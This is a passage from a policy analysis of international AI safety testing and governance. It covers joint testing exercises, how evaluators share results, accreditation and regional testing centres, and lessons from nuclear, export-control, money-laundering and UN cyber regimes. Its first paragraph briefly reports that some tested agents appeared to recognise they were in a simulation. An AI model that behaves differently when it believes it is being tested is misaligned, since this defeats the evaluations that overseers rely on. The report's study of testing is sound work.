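*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task. Each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. In a few cases the agents also appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may not match their behaviour in real use.

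The pass rates are therefore weak evidence that safeguards fail more often outside English, but the grading errors are a stronger reason for wider participation. The two automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient, and the disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. An institute that relied on automatic graders would make the most mistakes in languages that its own staff might not read.

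India did not take part, so staff at other countries' institutes graded the Telugu and Hindi answers. Neither language test included Portuguese, Indonesian or Kazakh, so Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan learned little about how models behave in their main languages. Those three countries were informed of the results. Kenya took part in drafting by writing some of the tasks, and it helped analyse the records of the cyber tests.

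#### What weaker models cannot teach

Britain, Australia and the EU ran the cyber tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU's part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but warns that this might not hold for better models. In the British tests of Mythos Preview a year later, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

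This supports the argument that judging a test takes practice on frontier models. An official trained only on older models might accept a token limit far too low to reveal what a new one can do. But a government does not need a £66 million institute to learn to ask about the token limit, because a few people who have run such tests could advise it.

The United States helped lead the first test but is not among the listed participants in the third. NIST (2026) says the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

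### The test nobody else may see

The network wants evaluations that others can repeat, but this is difficult for the most dangerous abilities. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, warns that later models may be trained on published questions and that attackers may learn from them.

A secret test avoids both problems, but other governments then have to take the tester's word for the result. They may have reason to hesitate, because an American agency that uses a classified benchmark to clear an American model or condemn a Chinese one also helps American companies. The agency may be right in both cases, but a government such as Brazil's has no way to check.

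ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. Its examples of trusted bodies include the network's members, so Kenya could receive details that Brazil would not. Adan and colleagues would be stricter about tests that affect national security, suggesting that the methods might best be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence, which would probably leave Kenya out. They also warn that companies may refuse to let an institute test a model if they expect it to pass the results on.

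*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the two institutes share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The safest kinds to share, such as testing software and advice on setting up an institute, would help Indonesia build its own testing body but would not show whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

### Sending the questions instead of the model

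A tester can describe a secret test without revealing its questions. ISED recommends explaining how the questions were written and checked, perhaps with invented examples. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure, because even a report on possible misuse can draw attention to it. The British institute already publishes scores from tests that outsiders can't fully inspect. Indonesia can learn from these reports what the testers found, but can't tell from them whether the testers made a mistake.

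A result is easier to believe if a second institute obtains it too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has tried part of this. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that France supplied an internal cyber benchmark for the second joint test and Britain ran it on Mistral Large. More than one government had therefore worked with the questions, which stayed within a small group.

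Kenya's fraud tasks suggest a cheaper method for states without access. Kenya wrote the tasks and Singapore ran them. Britain could do the same with an unreleased model, if the developer agreed, and send Kenya the results. Kenya would not need the model, a secure building or a large computing budget, and it would get an answer to a question it had chosen. After release, it could run the same tasks on the public version and ask Britain to explain any large difference. The check would be rough because the two versions might have different safeguards, but it could expose a careless or dishonest tester.

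### Accredited testers and regional centres

Governments could also rely on private evaluators that a recognised body has approved. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accreditation as part of a market in testing, along with public tools and clear guidelines. NAAIMES's (2026) guidance for third-party evaluators could supply some of the accreditation criteria. No international scheme for accrediting frontier-model testers appears to exist yet.

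With accreditation, a government has to trust whoever issues the certificates. If only American and British bodies issued them, a laboratory in Nairobi would need their approval before anyone accepted its results. Brazil and Kenya could ask for seats on the accrediting body, which would cost far less than building their own institutes and would let them help decide who counts as a competent tester.

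If 20 states equally funded a regional institute of the kind Adan and colleagues suggest, with a tenth of the British institute's budget, each would pay about £330,000 a year. The closest existing example, the EU's AI Office, can test models on behalf of 27 states, but its authority to do so comes from a law. No similar centre appears to exist in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A developer that gives Singapore no early access is unlikely to give it to a centre answering to 20 governments, so a new centre would probably have to begin with open-weight models. It could still pool scarce specialists and test models in several countries' languages.

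### Testers inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see models in development, as well as internal test results that outsiders rarely get. In September 2026, OpenAI indicated that it would support giving independent evaluators access like that of its employees (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating an agreement to test each other's models, but it would cover only models already on sale and had not been concluded by 22 September.

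These plans reserve no place for foreign governments. The companies could invite a few testers from other countries' institutes, who would work on company premises and take no files home. A Kenyan tester might then report whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold without revealing how the test worked, and Kenya would have a report from someone it had chosen.

The US government could still prevent this with another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, which covered even foreigners working in San Francisco. Exempting approved evaluators from any future order would solve that problem, and the government could vet them before they started.

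## What other international regimes show about membership

Since the 1950s, governments have tried both small groups of capable states and universal forums to set rules on nuclear material, weapons technology, money laundering and state hacking. The record doesn't fit either side's claim about AI rules very well. Supporters of the safety institutes' network think a few capable governments write better rules than a hundred could, and write them faster. Supporters of a universal forum reply that states follow rules they helped to make.

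### Nuclear suppliers and dual-use exporters

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 a group of fifteen published common guidelines for nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Brazil and Kazakhstan take part in those decisions, although they joined long after the founders wrote the first rules. India, Indonesia and Kenya are not members and are only informed of what the group decides.

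India can buy reactors and fuel from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group without belonging to it. In 2008 Washington persuaded the group to exempt India from its ban on supplying states that do not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India applied to join in 2016, but China and some other members objected because it has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it has no vote on the terms of the trade.

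Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have mostly followed its guidelines, though the group cannot punish one that doesn't. After joining in 2004, China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. It replaced a Cold War committee of Western allies in 1996 and had 33 founding members. It now has 42, including Russia and, since 2017, India. China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Kazakhstan are not members. Members agree by consensus on lists of sensitive items, but each issues its own licences, so compliance is hard to judge.

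Russia's power to block changes has made the lists difficult to update since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have responded by adding similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment to their own laws.

In an earlier case closer to AI, the members added controls in 2013 on software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools and information they needed to find and report flaws. The members did not agree on a correction until December 2017.

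### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953. The United States and seven friendly governments prepared a draft statute, then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India in 1956. A conference of 81 states approved the text that October, about five weeks after the conference opened, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Brazil and India helped with the drafting before either had a nuclear power station.

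The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes 178 of the UN's 193 members, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Its board has 35 seats. Ten go to the states that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The rest go to the leading states of other regions and to states that the full membership elects.

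The board can decide by majority. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Brazil and India in favour and Indonesia abstaining. Kenya and Kazakhstan can also stand for election to the board, so all five states can gain a vote.

Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took about thirteen years from its founding to produce a model agreement on inspections. The delay probably had less to do with the size of the membership than with the fact that most states had no duty to accept such inspections until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. A committee open to every member then finished the text in less than a year, with about 50 members taking part.

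The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that other states may refuse to join if the United States and China write the first AI rules. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee that included Brazil and India. The committee won some changes, but Brazil and India refused to sign a treaty that let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. Brazil joined in 1998, and India still has not.

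Most members have kept to their inspection agreements, with serious exceptions. Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to fight money laundering. Its founding members, fifteen countries and the European Commission, published forty recommendations nine months later. FATF now has 40 members and decides by consensus.

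In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began to publish a list of "non-cooperative" places outside its membership. Banks elsewhere treated business from those places as risky, which made trade and borrowing harder for the places listed. FATF listed 23 in all, and by October 2006 every one had changed its laws enough to be removed.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Indonesia on its list of non-cooperative countries in 2001, removed it in 2005 and made it a full member in 2023. Indonesia therefore got a vote 22 years after it was first listed. Brazil and India had become members earlier. Kenya and Kazakhstan belong only to regional affiliates, through which FATF can consult them. FATF still put Kenya on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring in February 2024.

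These outsiders complied with rules they had not written, which suggests that obedience does not require consent. But FATF's own reviews have found that countries are much better at passing laws against money laundering than at the harder task of catching launderers.

### The UN talks on state hacking

The UN's first Group of Governmental Experts on cyber security met in 2004 and 2005. Each group drew its experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council and a limited number of other states, at first ten, chosen by region. Critics found the groups too opaque and exclusive, according to *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The first group produced no agreed report, partly because the permanent members disagreed (Samuel, 2025).

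In 2015 the fourth group, which had twenty members, wrote eleven voluntary norms, including not attacking another country's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting one's territory be used for wrongful cyber operations. Brazil, as chair, and Kenya, as a member, both took part in drafting them. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on every state to follow it, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

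The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies, an American-backed expert group and a Russian-backed working group open to all member states. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. A second open working group then ran until July 2025, and a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026.

Opening the talks did not change the substance of the rules. States proposed new norms in the second open group, but UNIDIR found that none had enough support to enter the final report. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, states also failed to adopt a checklist for applying the norms and put off a decision on a UN fund for poorer countries. The most detailed guidance on the norms came in 2021 from the last small expert group.

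Wider membership brought practical gains. States created a worldwide directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. The United States and China have promised a similar channel for AI, but only to each other. Brazil and other states resisted wording on commercial hacking tools that might limit developing countries' lawful access, and the final report recognises those countries' need for access. Brazil had no vote in 2013 when Wassenaar's members wrote their controls on similar software.

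Poorer states also took part in the discussions. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026) that between 71 and 92 states spoke in each session of the second open group, and that the number of African speakers sometimes doubled. UNIDIR counted statements on threats by country: 44 by Russia, 17 by the United States, 16 each by Brazil and Indonesia, 12 by Kazakhstan, 10 by India and 9 by Kenya.

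Some of those states now have leading roles. El Salvador chairs the Global Mechanism, and Egypt and Malaysia each help to lead one of its two thematic groups, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) report in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* that both open groups reached consensus, compared with four of the six expert groups. But consensus texts can still be weak, and Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, criticises the watered-down language on putting the norms into practice. Dominioni and Persi Paoli attribute the modest results to a dispute over whether to write new rules or apply old ones, to wars and other crises, and to caution about sovereignty. Similar divisions had also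 kept small groups from reaching consensus.

It is unclear whether the norms have changed what governments do. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article, argues that they have not, citing mainly the fraud compounds that operate openly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The compounds are good evidence that some states ignore the norm on territory, but nobody can count the attacks that governments decided not to carry out.

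### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Who wrote the first rules | Time taken | How members decide | How outsiders gained a say | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 suppliers, later 15 | About 3 years | Consensus of 48 | Existing members must all agree to admit them | Mostly good, no penalties |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 states | Over 2 years | Consensus of 42 | Existing members must all agree to admit them | Hard to judge, since each state licenses its own exports |
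| IAEA | 12 governments, then 81 | Under 4 years | Board can vote by majority | Brazil and India joined the drafting; any member can seek a board seat | Mostly good, with grave exceptions |
| FATF | 15 countries and the European Commission | 9 months | Consensus of 40 | Reform first, membership later | Good on laws, weaker on results |
| UN cyber talks | Experts from 20 states | 11 years | Consensus of all members | The General Assembly opened the talks in 2018 | Little evidence of change |

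The fastest and the slowest first rules both came from small groups. FATF's sixteen founding members had similar economies and wanted much the same thing. The first cyber group had fifteen members, but they included the United States, Russia and China. Agreement among the members seems to have mattered more than their number. On this evidence, the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration could write a threshold quickly if they wanted to. The United States and China might take years, even negotiating alone.

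A large organisation with majority voting can be more decisive than a smaller one that needs everyone's consent. The IAEA's board could act against Iran despite three objections, whereas a single member can stop Wassenaar from adding a chip to its list. The founders of the institution that the Call for Control asks governments to explore would have to choose between majority voting and unanimous consent.

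Small drafting groups have also won wide acceptance when they included states outside the leading alliance. Twelve governments drafted the IAEA statute, and 81 approved it within weeks. Experts from twenty states wrote the cyber norms, and the whole General Assembly accepted them. A small group can therefore save time without losing broad support, provided that its members are not all allies. The approach is less reliable when the leading states want a permanent privilege, as the NPT shows.

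Compliance depends more on the consequences of disobedience. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. FATF's record fits that finding. The cyber norms, which carry no penalty, also fit it, though in a different way.

### Belfield's four institutions

In 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, drew on the nuclear regime to describe four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. The main reward for taking part in each would be access to advanced AI chips.

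| Institution | What it would do | What a non-partner state would decide | What it would only accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and perhaps approval before release | Rules for its own laboratories, if it has any | Other governments' release decisions |
| International AI Agency | Set common safeguards, monitor them and share benefits | Whether to seek membership | Safeguards drafted by the first members |
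| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop large exports of advanced chips to states that do not meet the agency's safeguards | Whether to comply or go without | The conditions for buying chips |
| Allied project led by the United States | Train frontier models jointly | Nothing | The allies' choice of what to build and share |

The agency would grow out of the safety institutes' network and the AI summits. Belfield expected its members to be American allies and probably not China, because of mutual hostility and fears of spying. He was also counting on the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, which then lapsed.

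The Secure Chips Agreement would need active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would register chips, audit suppliers and perhaps require hardware that reveals a chip's location or stops it from working without permission. Belfield concedes that critics could call this division unfair, as they do the NPT's. His best reply is that chip controls already exist, and his agreement would at least offer a way out of them.

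Brazil and Indonesia might find that attractive, since Washington has published no test they could pass to get off its licence list. A certificate from an agency with clear criteria would be an improvement, and a bigger one if Brazil could sit on the agency's board, as it can at the IAEA. An agency of allies would not offer Brazil that seat.

Belfield compares the fourth institution most closely to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' tiers reflect their financial contributions and affect who gets the aircraft first. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Kenya could hope to buy access to the AI models the institution produces but would have no right to it.

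### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organisation to certify that a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

If Indonesia wanted a certificate, it would pass a law that met the standard, in whatever form suited its legal system, and show that its regulator could enforce that law. If it had too few inspectors, the organisation could monitor Indonesian companies on its behalf. There is a precedent for outside help in aviation. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, the international civil aviation body and several governments sent experts to help fix the problems.

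In the stronger version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. A government that failed to enforce them would lose its own access, which would weaken the usual temptation to leave enforcement to others.

Kenya would decide how to write its law and whether to use the organisation's inspectors, but it would have to accept the auditors' verdict and the duty to shut out uncertified countries. Its say over the standard would depend on the board, on which Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states to sit. They also suggest giving the most advanced states a greater say, as the IAEA does, and allow for a small group to start the regime and admit others later. Kenya would do best to join the drafting from the start, as Brazil and India did in 1956.

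The standard could reach well beyond frontier laboratories. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ operations as an example of a licensing threshold, a tenth of the European one, though they say it would need adjusting over time. Under the assumptions used earlier for chip caps, a start-up in Jakarta with 1,000 H100s would exceed it in about a month.

The larger difficulty is that the United States might stay outside the AI organisation, which is a real possibility given Trump's opposition to international control. Being listed by FATF hurts a country because American and European banks act on the lists. If the United States did not join the AI organisation, the stronger version would require Kenya, once certified, to refuse American AI products, which would probably harm Kenya far more than any American developer. The first members would therefore probably have to begin with certificates that inform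 buyers and carry no automatic ban.

### Where the comparisons break down

Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so even a threshold written in FATF's nine months could come after anyone could download a model that crossed it. An organisation would need a standing committee that could change technical limits by majority vote, without reopening the founding agreement.

The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* draws two lessons from the cyber talks, that the main adversaries must take part and that a decade of consensus-building is too slow for AI. Both are sensible, but they conflict, since disagreement among the great powers caused much of the delay. The column proposes that middle powers build something that the United States and China can join later. That would save time, but it would mean starting without the states where most frontier developers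 are.

A further problem is that an AI model can be copied without anything going missing, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure enriched uranium and check whether any is gone. Belfield therefore proposes controlling training, which needs huge and visible data centres. He notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

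That is a strong argument that chip controls could work, but it weakens the case for wide membership. If five governments can enforce a rule alone, they have little practical need for Indonesia's consent. The concentration also doesn't help control models people have already downloaded. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large clusters. Chinese laboratories' progress under the existing controls suggests that withholding chips delays rivals more than it stops them.

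Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. An international AI organisation that kept out companies and independent researchers would know too little to set a good threshold. This kind of exclusion has already happened at the UN's cyber body, where in 2026 states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). One state's objection is enough to block an applicant, and Russia objected to 43.

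Companies may resist inspection too. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system to verify the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would avoid this resistance by letting each government inspect its own AI laboratories, so that no foreign inspector saw their methods. The organisation would check the American regulator, which would check OpenAI. Kenya would then rely on the American regulator, but it could at least vote on what that regulator had to prove.
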